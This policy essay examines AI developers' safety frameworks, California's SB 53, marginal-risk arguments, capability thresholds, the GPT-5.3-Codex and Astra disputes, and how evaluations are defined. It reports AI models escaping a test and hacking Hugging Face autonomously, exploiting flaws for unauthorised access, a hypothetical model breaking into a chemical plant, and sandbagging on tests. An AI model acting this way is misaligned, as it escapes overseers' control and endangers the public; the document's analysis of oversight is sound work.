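Slow harm, like the widower's, is harder to fit within the definition. Suppose the invented company with the bad painkiller advice has 50 million users, and the advice kills one in 100,000 of them each year. That would be 500 deaths a year, each a separate incident. Even if all 500 happened on one afternoon, they would not count, because careless advice about painkillers is not on the list of conduct. A European regulator could treat any one of the deaths as a serious incident, but only if somebody connected it to the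 chatbot. That might never happen, because people also take the wrong dose without asking a chatbot.

A near miss is a dangerous event in which nobody gets hurt. Suppose a model working without supervision breaks into a chemical plant's control system, and an engineer disconnects it before it opens a valve. The break-in is strong evidence of a catastrophic risk, and the developer should consider it in its next assessment of the model. But the state may never hear about it, because three of the four kinds of critical safety incident in SB 53 require actual harm, and the fourth requires the model to have deceived its developer. By contrast, *Congress moves at tech pace*, an article on the forum LessWrong, notes that three of the four triggers in the federal FRONTIER bill require no harm.

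Milder near misses have already happened. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, notes that models have exploited previously unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to outside databases. It recommends that California ensure the government receives enough information about serious incidents. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* discusses one case, involving OpenAI and the model-sharing site Hugging Face, that reached the EU's AI regulators. It cites assessments that American state laws may be poorly equipped for such incidents, but warns that the European duty to report also has important limits.

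### Marginal risk

The exclusion for public information depends on the broader idea of marginal risk, the risk that a model adds beyond what existing tools or rival models already make possible. If anyone can find a recipe in a library, a chatbot that repeats it adds very little risk. The idea is more contentious when a developer compares its model with other companies' models instead of a library.

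Suppose that without AI models, the chance of a catastrophic biological attack is 1.0% a year. Five developers then release models one after another. Each model is slightly better at biology than the one before, attackers always use the best model they can get, and each release raises the annual chance by 0.3 percentage points. When the fifth developer assesses its model, the four earlier releases have already raised the chance to 2.2%. The new model would raise it to 2.5%, so the developer reports a marginal risk of 0.3 points, the same figure the other four found for their models. If each developer had promised never to add more than 0.5 points, all five would have kept their promises while the total risk rose by 1.5 points, to two and a half times its original level.

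Each company's share looks even smaller once all five models are on sale. If any one of the first four developers withdrew its model, attackers would go on using the fifth and the risk would stay at 2.5%, so each of the four has a marginal risk of zero. Withdrawing only the fifth model would lower the risk to 2.2%, while withdrawing all five would lower it to 1.0%. The companies' marginal risks therefore add up to 0.3 points, a fifth of the 1.5 points they created together. If each company later released a better model that added another 0.3 points, the total risk would reach 4.0%, although no company would have reported more than 0.3 points for any model.

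Marginal risk is still the right figure for some decisions. The fifth developer can't make its rivals withdraw, so it can prevent only 0.3 points by holding back. Holding back might even do harm. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the cautious company would lose its chance to do safety research. Its current policy therefore separates what the company will do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. In the previous version, Anthropic promised to bring the absolute risk of its own models down to an acceptable level whatever other developers did. It says that the situation it fears has not yet arisen but looks likely enough to prepare for.

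But every developer can make this argument at the same time. Anthropic's definition of marginal risk analysis refers to the risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems". Anthropic can't avoid those risks, but its rivals could, and so could a government with power over all five companies. A regulator that judged each release by its marginal risk would approve every step from 1.0% to 2.5%. Marginal risk can help one company decide what to do, but it is a poor basis for deciding how much risk the public should bear.

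It is also difficult to check, because a developer needs to know how well its rivals' safeguards work, and Anthropic admits that it will often lack enough information to compare itself with competitors. A company that wants to release a model also has an incentive to assume that its rivals' models are dangerous.

Anthropic's policy does put limits on the argument. The company promises to report the absolute risk that remains after its safeguards, and to acknowledge when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms even if it adds little to the total. If it finds that the industry-wide risk is high and relies partly on marginal risk to justify going ahead, it must also publish:

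- what it knows about competitors' capabilities and safeguards;
- how the comparison affected its assessment;
- the benefits, if any, of continuing;
- what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

If the argument plays a major role in the report, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a second oversight body, must approve the report along with the chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy. These constraints would let an outsider see that the baseline had moved, but they apply only after Anthropic itself has concluded that the industry-wide risk is high.

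### Fixing the baseline

A developer could avoid the problem by always comparing its model with the same baseline. Pistillo reports that several researchers want the frameworks to define absolute risk above a stated baseline. In the example, the fifth developer would compare 2.5% with the original 1.0% and report the full increase of 1.5 percentage points, which would be hard to mistake for a small change.

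Anthropic already uses a fixed baseline in one part of its policy. Its threshold for new chemical and biological weapons asks whether a well-resourced team could use the model to do work that would otherwise require one of a few hundred world-leading specialists. A footnote gives an example of what "otherwise" could mean: a world with only the best AI models of 2023. The company can therefore use a fixed baseline to decide whether a model is dangerous, and a moving one to help decide whether to release it anyway.

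A fixed baseline becomes less realistic every year. If a free model could already replace the specialists, safeguards on a weaker commercial model would inconvenience biologists but barely slow an attacker. The fifth developer could also object that reporting 1.5 points would attribute to it risk that four other companies had already created. Publishing both figures would address most of that objection.

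The state laws take a middle course. They let a developer compare its model's answers with information that is already public, but the source of that information can't be a foundation model, so a developer can't excuse dangerous answers by showing that a rival's chatbot gives them too. This protection may weaken over time if people post enough AI-written instructions online. A developer could then argue that the source is an ordinary website, and the laws have no rule about whether a person or an AI wrote the page.

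## Capability thresholds in company safety frameworks

Safety frameworks consist largely of if-then commitments. The company promises that if a model can do X, safeguard Y will be in place before the company goes any further. X is the capability threshold. A company can make this promise years before any model reaches X.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds, "High" and "Critical", in each of three fields: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model that reaches "High" in biology or cybersecurity needs safeguards against misuse before release. A model that reaches "Critical" in any field needs safeguards during development, even if OpenAI never plans to sell it. An internal panel, the Safety Advisory Group, reviews the test results and recommends what to do. OpenAI's leadership appoints the panel and makes the final decision. It can act without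 consulting the panel, but the board can reverse its decision.

### How the wording picks the tests

In biology, a model is High if it gives novices (people with a basic technical background) "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to make a known biological or chemical threat. "Counterfactual" means beyond what they could do with the tools of 2021, a fixed baseline like the one in Anthropic's policy. The most direct evidence would come from an experiment in which testers could ask 50 biology students to grow a harmless stand-in for a dangerous virus, let half use the model, and compare how many in each half succeed.

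That experiment would provide little evidence about whether a model meets OpenAI's Critical threshold. A model meets it if it can "enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat vector", or if it can operate laboratory equipment to make a biological threat from start to finish with no human involved. To test the first criterion, OpenAI would need experts instead of students, and a safe way to judge whether a weapon nobody has built would work.

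Anthropic's threshold for new weapons is whether a model could stand in for one of a few hundred leading specialists, so testers need to compare the model with those specialists. In March 2025, Anthropic added a threshold for help to "moderately resourced state programs", which required testers to consider what a government laboratory lacks. A model that could teach beginners to culture a known germ but couldn't help a leading virologist could meet OpenAI's High threshold but not Anthropic's threshold for new weapons.

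In practice, OpenAI relies heavily on written questions. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) reports four biology tests for a programming model, all made up of questions about laboratory work. The model scored below the median expert's 42% on 108 questions about mistakes in published lab procedures, but above the median specialist's 22.1% on 350 virology questions. Neither result shows whether a novice with the model could grow anything. OpenAI treated the model as having High capability in biology anyway, as it had with other recent models.

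OpenAI has also described its High threshold for cybersecurity in two ways. Under the framework, a model reaches the threshold if it removes bottlenecks to large-scale hacking, for instance by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. In OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience*, a model also qualifies if it can "meaningfully assist" with complex, stealthy break-ins. A model that made a skilled hacker twice as fast but couldn't finish an attack alone would meet the second description and arguably not the first. Testing for assistance requires comparing hackers who have the model with hackers who don't, while automation can be tested by just running the model on a practice network.

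OpenAI tested GPT-5.3-Codex for automation. It studied past cyberattacks that had done severe harm, concluded that each had needed three skills, and chose a benchmark for each skill. A model has to pass all three to count as High, although OpenAI says that passing doesn't prove it is. The previous model, GPT-5.2-Codex, had fallen short on working consistently. It scored 87% on CVE-Bench, the benchmark for that skill, and GPT-5.3-Codex scored 90%. OpenAI ran 34 of the benchmark's challenges, so the difference is about one challenge. OpenAI also considered other evidence in its decision, but a model can evidently end up on one side of a threshold by a small margin.

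A numerical threshold leaves less to judgement, but people can still argue about which models it covers. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher describes a rule at xAI, the developer of Grok, against deploying any model that lies more than 50% of the time on the MASK benchmark. A week after publishing the rule, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which had scored 71.9%. The company said the rule didn't apply to a coding model. Its later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49%.

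Gallagher, who writes for the Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks whether AI companies keep their safety promises, also describes a dispute with Google about when to test again. In its Frontier Safety Framework, Google promises a new evaluation when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". In February 2026 Google updated Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini 3 model. The new version scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. When the Midas Project asked about new risk evaluations, a spokesperson replied that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so that model's existing evaluations applied, and later added that Google had done further safety tests. A week afterwards Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro, and Gallagher suspects that the updated Deep Think had been running on that model all along. The puzzles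 don't measure skill with weapons, but a rise from 31% to 85% seems clearly to be a "material increase in performance".

### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

GPT-5.3-Codex, which OpenAI released on February 5, 2026, was the company's first model to be classified as High in cybersecurity. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model had reached the threshold, but treated it as High because it couldn't rule that out.

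Under the framework, a model rated High in cybersecurity needs tighter security and protections against both misuse by customers and misalignment. Misalignment here means the model acting against its developers' intentions, for example by sabotaging research or copying itself out of the company. OpenAI must have the misalignment protections in place for "large-scale internal deployment", when its own staff use the model heavily.

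The Midas Project said that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without the misalignment safeguards. OpenAI replied that the model didn't need them. In a note in the system card, OpenAI called its own wording "ambiguous" and said it had meant to require these safeguards only when High cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy. The framework defines long-range autonomy as the ability to carry out a long series of actions, enough for something like a cyberattack, without human direction. OpenAI believed that the model didn't have this ability.

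The disputed words come from a table with one column for risks and another for safeguards. This is how the two readings compare with the text:

| Passage in the framework | For OpenAI's reading | For the Midas Project's reading |
|---|---|---|
| Risk column | Names the danger of a model that bypasses OpenAI's controls "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy | Also names a danger that doesn't depend on autonomy, the growth of ordinary cyberattacks |
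| Safeguards column | Its heading calls the safeguards "risk-specific", so no risk could mean no safeguard | Requires misalignment safeguards without mentioning autonomy |
| Entry on long-range autonomy | Calls for a misalignment report when a model is High in any field, which suggests that autonomy is the trigger | Would still matter for biology, where being High doesn't by itself require misalignment safeguards |
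| Appendix on misalignment | Accepts a lack of autonomy as a sufficient answer to the risk | Expects the developer to show that lack with autonomy tests |

The Midas Project's reading fits the text better than OpenAI's, although OpenAI's does explain why the safeguards exist, since a model that can't act alone for long is unlikely to escape. The appendix is the strongest evidence, because OpenAI would hardly need to offer "lack of autonomous capability" as a way to meet the requirement if models without autonomy were exempt from it. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, also thought the documents were clear, writing, "It doesn't look ambiguous to me" (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*).

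The two readings differ in what OpenAI had to show. On the Midas Project's reading, OpenAI had to show that the model couldn't act alone or put some other protection in place. OpenAI thought it was enough to have no evidence that the model could act alone. But in the same document, OpenAI applied the opposite rule to hacking ability, assuming the model had the capability if it couldn't be ruled out. If OpenAI had applied that rule to autonomy, both readings might have led to the same safeguards.

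OpenAI had been monitoring its staff's use of its coding models for five months, and took the results as a sign that GPT-5.3-Codex had a low propensity for misalignment. But OpenAI conceded that the monitoring, which worked after the fact, couldn't prevent harm well enough to satisfy the framework's requirements for a report on internal risks.

### Measuring long-range autonomy

OpenAI also conceded that it had no threshold and no robust test for long-range autonomy, a capability on which one of its safeguards depended. It relied on proxies such as TerminalBench, a benchmark of computer tasks, and on the judgement of internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group. Its framework lists long-range autonomy as a "research category", a label for capabilities that OpenAI wants to study further before tracking them formally, in some cases because it can't yet measure them rigorously.

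The outside evidence was suggestive but not conclusive. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which had early access, saw the model make progress on hard cybersecurity tasks over "tens of hours" and find new software flaws. The Midas Project pointed out that OpenAI's previous, less advanced model already led benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. However, a model that can spend 30 hours looking for flaws in a program may still be unable to plan an attack, trick an employee into giving up a password and avoid the security team.

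A more realistic test of long-range autonomy would place the model in a copy of a company's network, with simulated employees who answer email, and give it a target and three days to work without human help. Someone would still have to choose the threshold for success. A model that completes the attack in 7 of 20 attempts would count as having long-range autonomy if the threshold were one in four, but not if it were one in two. A success rate of 7 in 20 might be enough for an attacker who can try again every week.

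No public ruling appears to have settled the dispute. In February, California's Attorney General, who enforces SB 53, would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. In July, OpenAI models broke out of a test and hacked the model-sharing site Hugging Face, reportedly working on their own for days. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, asked where the safeguards were now that OpenAI's models clearly had long-range autonomy.

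The state responded to that incident with a subpoena to OpenAI in September, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026), and a lawsuit in November. The department's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) accuses OpenAI of misleading the public and of knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards. The department presents the suit as a response to cybersecurity incidents, so the case may never establish what "in conjunction with" meant in February.

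### The duty to follow one's own framework

SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and forbids misleading statements about whether they have done so. Gallagher puts the maximum penalty at $1 million per violation. A judge might therefore have to interpret a phrase that OpenAI's staff put in a table in 2025, whereas a few months earlier the argument would have been about OpenAI's reputation.

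The law lets the developer decide most of what that duty requires. If two companies have equally dangerous models and neither installs misalignment safeguards, a company that promised them for every model that is High in cybersecurity has broken its framework, while one that promised to "consider appropriate measures" probably hasn't. Johnston called it embarrassing for OpenAI to miss such a low bar, since a developer only has to adopt a plan of its choice, be honest about it and change it when necessary.

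This gives companies a reason to promise less. Gallagher says Anthropic has done so by keeping two documents. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, the company published a Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy the law. Gallagher describes it as much thinner than the Responsible Scaling Policy, with risk tiers but no binding safeguards attached to them. The more detailed policy remains voluntary. An auditor who checked Anthropic against its compliance framework would probably find that it had complied, but would learn little about whether it had kept the more demanding promises in its voluntary policy.

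The arrangement has some merit, because a company may be more willing to set itself difficult goals if missing one isn't an offence. Dean Ball, a policy writer whom Gallagher cites, says SB 53 is arguably better for not prescribing standards, because the technology is changing too fast for policymakers to know which are best. Gallagher accepts that politicians shouldn't write the technical rules, but would give the job to an independent body like the Financial Accounting Standards Board, which writes the accounting rules for American companies.

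Even a law that lets developers decide the content of their safety frameworks could deal with ambiguity more firmly. The Midas Project argues that if OpenAI's rules were unclear, the company should have clarified them before the release. A regulator could require this, or could hold a developer to the stricter reading until the developer publishes a change. Otherwise, a company that writes vague rules can choose how to read them after it knows which reading is easier to meet.

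### Anthropic's policy from 2023 to 2026

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy was a set of if-then commitments based on fixed levels of protection, called AI Safety Levels (ASLs). As a model's capabilities grew, the company had to meet the standard for the next level or pause.

When version 2.0 appeared in October 2024, Anthropic published a list of ways in which it had fallen short of the first version:

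- It had finished one round of tests three days after the three-month deadline.
- It had replaced the policy's placeholder tests of autonomy without updating the policy, which one reading of the text required.
- Some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability.
- The tests in one field couldn't establish the safety margin that the policy called for.

Anthropic judged that these problems had created no more than minimal risk, which is plausible, and few companies volunteer a list of their own problems. But it also resolved some of the problems by changing the rules. The new policy extended the testing interval to six months. Anthropic concluded that it needed "more flexibility" as well as better tracking of its compliance.

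Smaller edits also changed what the policy required. In March 2025, version 2.1 split the threshold for automated AI research into two levels, the lower one being the ability to fully automate entry-level research work. In May, version 2.2 changed a footnote to exclude all sophisticated insiders from the thieves that ASL-3 security has to stop. The policy had already excluded highly sophisticated insiders working for a foreign state. Anthropic could then meet the standard even if a skilled employee acting alone could steal a model.

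By early 2026 Anthropic was struggling to apply its thresholds. On February 10 it announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the lower threshold for automated research, but said that ruling this out was becoming harder and depended on assessments "more subjective than we would like". It still published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, similar to the one it would have had to produce if the model had crossed the threshold. In the same week, OpenAI explained why its uncertainty about autonomy did not trigger extra safeguards.

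### The move to risk reports

Two weeks later, version 3.0 replaced most of this structure. Anthropic now publishes Risk Reports, which assess the danger from all its deployed models together, and a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which sets out goals. The new policy also separated the company's commitments from its recommendations for the industry. According to Gallagher, Anthropic dropped its central promise to pause development if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place.

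Holden Karnofsky, who helped to design the original policy, said one reason for the change was that the old version had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". If crossing a threshold means stopping work while competitors carry on, everyone who helps to decide whether a model has crossed it has a reason to say no. Karnofsky doesn't believe that Anthropic made unreasonable decisions under this pressure. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told TIME that the company couldn't make commitments on its own while competitors were "blazing ahead".

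Karnofsky's argument deserves more credit than critics usually give it, because a threshold is useless if nobody dares to report that a model has crossed it. A milder consequence could lead companies to test more honestly. But softening the consequence also confirms Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht's July 2024 prediction that companies would discard such policies once they became inconvenient. OpenAI's framework deals with competition more narrowly. OpenAI may lower its safeguards if it confirms that a rival has released an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards, but it must say so publicly, avoid meaningfully increasing the overall risk, and remain more protective than the rival.

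The change also affects what outsiders can check. Under the old policy, a critic could ask whether a model had crossed a threshold and whether the matching safeguard was in place. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, instead makes a long argument from numbered claims, including that unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely" and that catastrophic harm from it is "somewhat likely to be mitigated". This gives far more information than a yes or no, and experts can challenge it claim by claim, as METR's reviewers did with an Anthropic report on the same subject. But it is less clear which finding would oblige the company to stop.

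The roadmap's goals are easier to check. In February, for instance, Anthropic set a goal of building an internal method for finding ways around its weapons safeguards that was at least as good as its public reward programme. It gave a deadline of January 1, 2027 and said it had "moderate confidence" of success. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records the goal as completed on October 6, 2026. Anyone can check that this date is before the deadline, but Anthropic wrote the goal and decided that it had been met.

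Anthropic has kept changing the wording. In version 3.0 of its policy, the threshold for automated AI research was the ability to "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers noticed that this could mean doubling the rate at which AI improves or doubling the productivity of researchers. Anthropic chose the first meaning in version 3.1, in April. This threshold is probably harder to reach, because progress also depends on computing power, so researchers could become twice as productive without AI improving twice as fast. Anthropic said that the edit didn't significantly change the policy, but it would have raised the threshold for anyone who had understood it in the second sense.

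Version 3.2 gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request outside reviews of Risk Reports, and version 3.3 revised the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons. Version 3.4, the fifth version in four and a half months, took effect on July 8 and was still the latest on Anthropic's list in early December. Outsiders can follow the changes in marked-up copies that Anthropic publishes, but they need to check which version was in force before accusing the company of breaking it.

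### Astra and the Critical threshold

A model reaches OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity if it meets either of two conditions. The first is that it can build, without human help, "functional zero-day exploits of all severity levels" (working attacks on previously undiscovered flaws) against "many hardened real-world critical systems". The second is that it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. Under the framework, OpenAI must "halt further development" of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard.

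Several experts thought the models behind the Hugging Face hack had already crossed this line in July (Nolan, 2026, *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has*). OpenAI didn't answer when asked whether they had. Johnston thought the models were Critical on a plain reading, but acknowledged that the phrase "of all severity levels" left room for doubt. The phrase might require flaws that give an attacker control of a computer's whole operating system, and it wasn't clear that the models had found any.

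OpenAI resolved a similar question differently for its next model, Astra, which had played no part in the hack. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated August 7, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra was Critical. It paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet new security requirements. On August 18, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns by trial and reward, for OpenAI's latest models intended for release. The largest planned training run was still on hold. New monitoring increased the computing needed for the work it covered by roughly 20%.

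OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) made the designation official on September 1. In expert-led tests, Astra had found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and combined them into an attack that took over the computer when someone opened a file. It had also gone from an ordinary user account to full control of a hardened operating system. On a benchmark of 20 recent browser flaws, it had found and used two further, previously unknown flaws.

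This is strong evidence of hacking ability, but OpenAI still had to interpret the threshold. A sceptic could have argued that a browser and an operating system aren't "many" critical systems, or that the tests hadn't covered every level of severity. OpenAI could have used the vague wording to justify rating Astra only High, but it chose the more burdensome rating.

So a company's self-written threshold did affect its behavior. OpenAI delayed training, used computing power for monitoring and initially restricted Astra's most advanced cybersecurity abilities to a small group of testers. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) also reported OpenAI's warning that the safeguards might interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to security. The threshold was not the only reason for the slowdown, because OpenAI also cited the Hugging Face incident, and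 embarrassment might have led it to pause even without a framework.

Whether OpenAI did what the framework required is also debatable. Smaller-scale training continued during the pauses, so they weren't halts in the ordinary sense. OpenAI could reply that the duty to halt lasts only until it has specified suitable safeguards, and that it was specifying them. But the 2025 framework describes safeguards only for High models, and OpenAI had written that it expected to update the document before any model became Critical. Instead, it announced that it would "evolve" the framework on August 18, eleven days after the first warning about Astra. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) describes the plan as a rewrite of a document that mostly dates from 2023. OpenAI was therefore still working out what a Critical model required when it already had one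 that it wanted to release.

Release depended on whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique on LessWrong, had called this standard "super vague" even for High models, since anyone would want the risk sufficiently reduced at any level of danger. OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a test of attempts to get around its cybersecurity rules, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In another test, GPT-5.6 Sol went after forbidden targets 56% of the time when it ran without its usual safeguards, and Astra never did. These are large improvements, but the framework has no figure to compare them with, so OpenAI had to decide for itself that they were sufficient.

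Less than two weeks after the designation, the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 again. The group alleged that OpenAI had released Astra without publishing risk assessments it had promised, including one on the danger of losing control of a model (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*).

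## What counts as an evaluation, and who may call it independent

A capability threshold only works if somebody tests whether a model has reached it. The Frontier Model Forum would call such a test a safety evaluation, while Anthropic now reserves that term for tests of propensity. A developer could therefore describe the same model very differently depending on which definition it followed.

### One model under two definitions

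Suppose a developer trains a model and, before adding any safeguards, has its testers ask 100 hard questions about growing a dangerous virus. The model answers 80 correctly. The developer then trains the model to refuse such requests and adds a filter. When testers send the finished product 100 dangerous requests, it helps with two.

Under the Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations*, the 100 questions are a "maximal capability evaluation", which tests for the upper limit of a harmful ability before safeguards are added. Testers can retrain the model or give it extra tools, but they should have a particular kind of attacker in mind and not assume unlimited resources. The 100 requests are a "safeguard evaluation", which measures how much of that ability users can still access with safeguards in place. In the Forum's terms, the developer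 has a dangerous model with good safeguards.

Anthropic sums up a safety evaluation with the question, "Given a specific input, did the model do the right thing?" Only the test of the finished product measures this, and in that test the model does the right thing 98 times out of 100.

That figure matters more to the public as long as people can use the model only through the developer's website. If thieves copy the model and remove its training to refuse, the 80 correct answers become more important. But a developer that had promised to publish all its safety evaluations, in Anthropic's sense of the term, could keep the promise without mentioning the 80.

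Anthropic's definition covers some harms that capability tests miss. It includes requests that users mean harmlessly but that carry a high risk of unintended harm, such as a question about the right dose of a drug, and it considers how severe the harm would be. A wrong painkiller dose would therefore count as a failure, even though it broke no rule in the invented company's usage policy. A capability test could easily miss this failure, since a model that does well on a medical exam may still answer a casual question carelessly.

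The Forum's taxonomy also includes uplift studies, which fit neither description well. Like the experiment with biology students, they compare people who have the model with people who don't, so they measure what people can do with it. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calls tests that measure this "contextual safety evaluations".

Anthropic hasn't always used the narrower definition. Its *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 describes "safety tests" that the company ran under its Responsible Scaling Policy, which relied on capability thresholds. The new guide is for people who build propensity tests, so the narrower definition was probably chosen for convenience. Still, anyone comparing the company's safety evaluations across years has to check which definition applies.

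Government guidance deals more with how to run an evaluation. NAAIMES (2026), the network of government institutes that dropped "safety" from its name, organized its best-practice document around the steps third-party evaluators should follow. They choose an objective, design a protocol and then try to draw out the model's full ability (capability elicitation). The document builds on AI 800-2, guidance from the US standards agency NIST. Evaluators could use these steps to test either capability or propensity, but would have to decide which before starting.

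ISO's general vocabulary defines verification as confirming, from objective evidence, that something meets specified requirements. By this definition, the 80 answers and the two failures would verify nothing until someone wrote a requirement, such as "helps with no more than one dangerous request in 100", which the virology model would fail. In AI, the developer usually writes that requirement too.

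### Scoring a refusal

Safety training can interfere with capability tests. Astra had learned to refuse dangerous requests, so it sometimes declined the dangerous tasks that testers used to measure its abilities. Martino Lena (2026) reports in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* that OpenAI counted these refusals as successes in Astra's system card, on the assumption that the model could have done the tasks it refused.

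The effect can be large. Suppose a model attempts 100 tasks, solves 40, refuses 30 and fails at the other 30.

| How testers treat refusals | Calculation | Score | Assumption about the 30 refused tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 40 of 100 | 40% | The model could have done none of them |
| Leave them out | 40 of 70 | 57% | The model would have done as well on them as on the rest |
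| Count them as successes | 70 of 100 | 70% | The model could have done all of them |

If the developer had set a capability threshold at 50%, the model would be below it under the first rule and above it under the other two. Batalis recommends asking what a test measured and which claims that supports. This test supports the claim that the model can do at least 40% of the tasks. Any higher figure depends on a guess about the tasks it refused. Leaving those tasks out assumes the model would do as well on them as on the rest, which is doubtful if it refuses the most dangerous tasks and those are also the hardest.

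OpenAI's rule errs on the side of caution because it makes a model look more capable, which makes stronger safeguards more likely. The company was similarly cautious when it rated GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cybersecurity.

But the rule makes it hard to compare models. Suppose the next model solves 35 tasks, refuses 50 and fails at 15. Its score rises from 70% to 85% if refusals count as successes, and falls from 40% to 35% if they count as failures. The model may be more capable than its predecessor, or it may only refuse more often. A competitor could also cite an inflated score to argue that its own model adds little marginal risk.

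The true figure could also be higher than 70%, because some of the 30 failures might be sandbagging, where a model deliberately does badly because it has detected a test. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes giving several outside organisations access to models' written reasoning, partly so that they could look for this. It also describes "helpful-only" models, which developers train to answer any request, however harmful. Testing one of these would remove most of the refusals and therefore most of the problem. The Forum wants capability tests to come before safeguards for the same reason.

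If the same 100 tasks made up a propensity test, the 30 refusals would count in the model's favour, although OpenAI's rule would treat them as evidence of danger in the capability test. The 30 failed attempts would be harder to classify. A tester who cared about willingness would mark 70% of the responses unsafe, while one who counted only useful help would mark 40%.

Martino Lena says that deciding how to score refusals means choosing which error to prefer, and she considers OpenAI's choice defensible. But she objects that the system card doesn't distinguish this choice from the purely technical decisions around it, so readers may not realise they could dispute it. She makes a similar point about OpenAI's decision to release Astra after monitoring of its reasoning had become less reliable. She wants the EU's AI Office to keep a public list of the points at which developers make such judgements.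 Developers would have to state what they chose at each point and why, but the Office wouldn't tell them what to choose. At present, the EU's Code of Practice lets developers decide much of what is relevant.

That seems a sensible way to handle a decision like the release of Astra. For refusals, it would be enough to have a simpler rule that developers publish the number of tasks solved, refused and failed, so that any reader could work out all three scores. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's innovation ministry (ISED), sets a similar general aim that evaluators should give enough information for others to understand and trust a result.

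The set-up of a test also affects its result. In a guide from May 2026, OpenAI tells outside evaluators which set-up suits which kind of claim. To show the most a system can do, they should use the best tools and the largest budget that a capable user would reasonably have. To compare two systems fairly, they should hold the tasks, scoring and budget fixed. If model A solves 60 tasks with tools built for it but 45 with a shared set, and model B solves 50 either way, A does better with its own tools and B does better with the shared set. OpenAI also asks evaluators to disclose the tools and the budget. This is good advice, though it means a developer has helped to write the method outsiders will use to test its products.

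### Words for who does the testing

An internal evaluation is carried out by the developer's staff. "External" can describe anybody else, including a contractor who works to the developer's instructions. "Third-party" should have a stricter meaning. In ISO's vocabulary for checking products, the first party is the supplier, the second party has an interest as a user of the product, and a third party is independent of the supplier and has no such interest. A bank that tests a chatbot before buying it is external to the developer, but it isn't a third party.

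OpenAI's 2025 definition of a third-party assessment is about purpose. It covers evaluations that "confirm or provide additional evidence" for claims about safety. The company described three kinds:

- evaluations in which outside organisations apply their own methods;
- reviews of OpenAI's methods;
- sessions in which specialists try the model on realistic tasks and fill in surveys about it.

OpenAI calls the first kind of evaluation "independent", meaning that outside testers choose the method. They were less free to publish, because OpenAI reviewed and approved publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy. One contract excerpt that the company released required written approval before any publication, and treated both the tester's work and the terms of the agreement as confidential. Another exempted non-commercial research on publicly released versions of a model. A testing organisation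 could therefore choose all of its pre-release tests and still need OpenAI's permission to publish the results.

OpenAI reviewed reports by METR, Apollo Research and others before publication, and it has approved critical material. METR's Lucas Sato listed what METR had redacted from its report on GPT-5, including details of a checklist of assurances and some longer extracts of the model's reasoning. Sato said that none of the redactions affected the conclusions, and that such a review was reasonable for a report "not intended as a robust formal oversight artifact". These reports would be easier to interpret if they all included a similar disclaimer.

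Reviews of method can be valuable even when the reviewers run no tests. Before OpenAI released its open-weight model gpt-oss, which anyone can download and alter, it retrained the model to see how dangerous an attacker could make it. Few outsiders had the computing power to repeat that work, so OpenAI asked outside reviewers to criticise its approach instead. It changed part of the procedure after their review and published its reasons for rejecting other suggestions. Reviewers who recommend changes to a test influence it, but they don't independently confirm the result.

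The word "embedded" became common in September 2026, after the hack of Hugging Face. Anthropic promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company with employee-like access, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised the same. Companies also signed a White House accord that, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), includes a pledge to work with "independent external auditors or evaluators".

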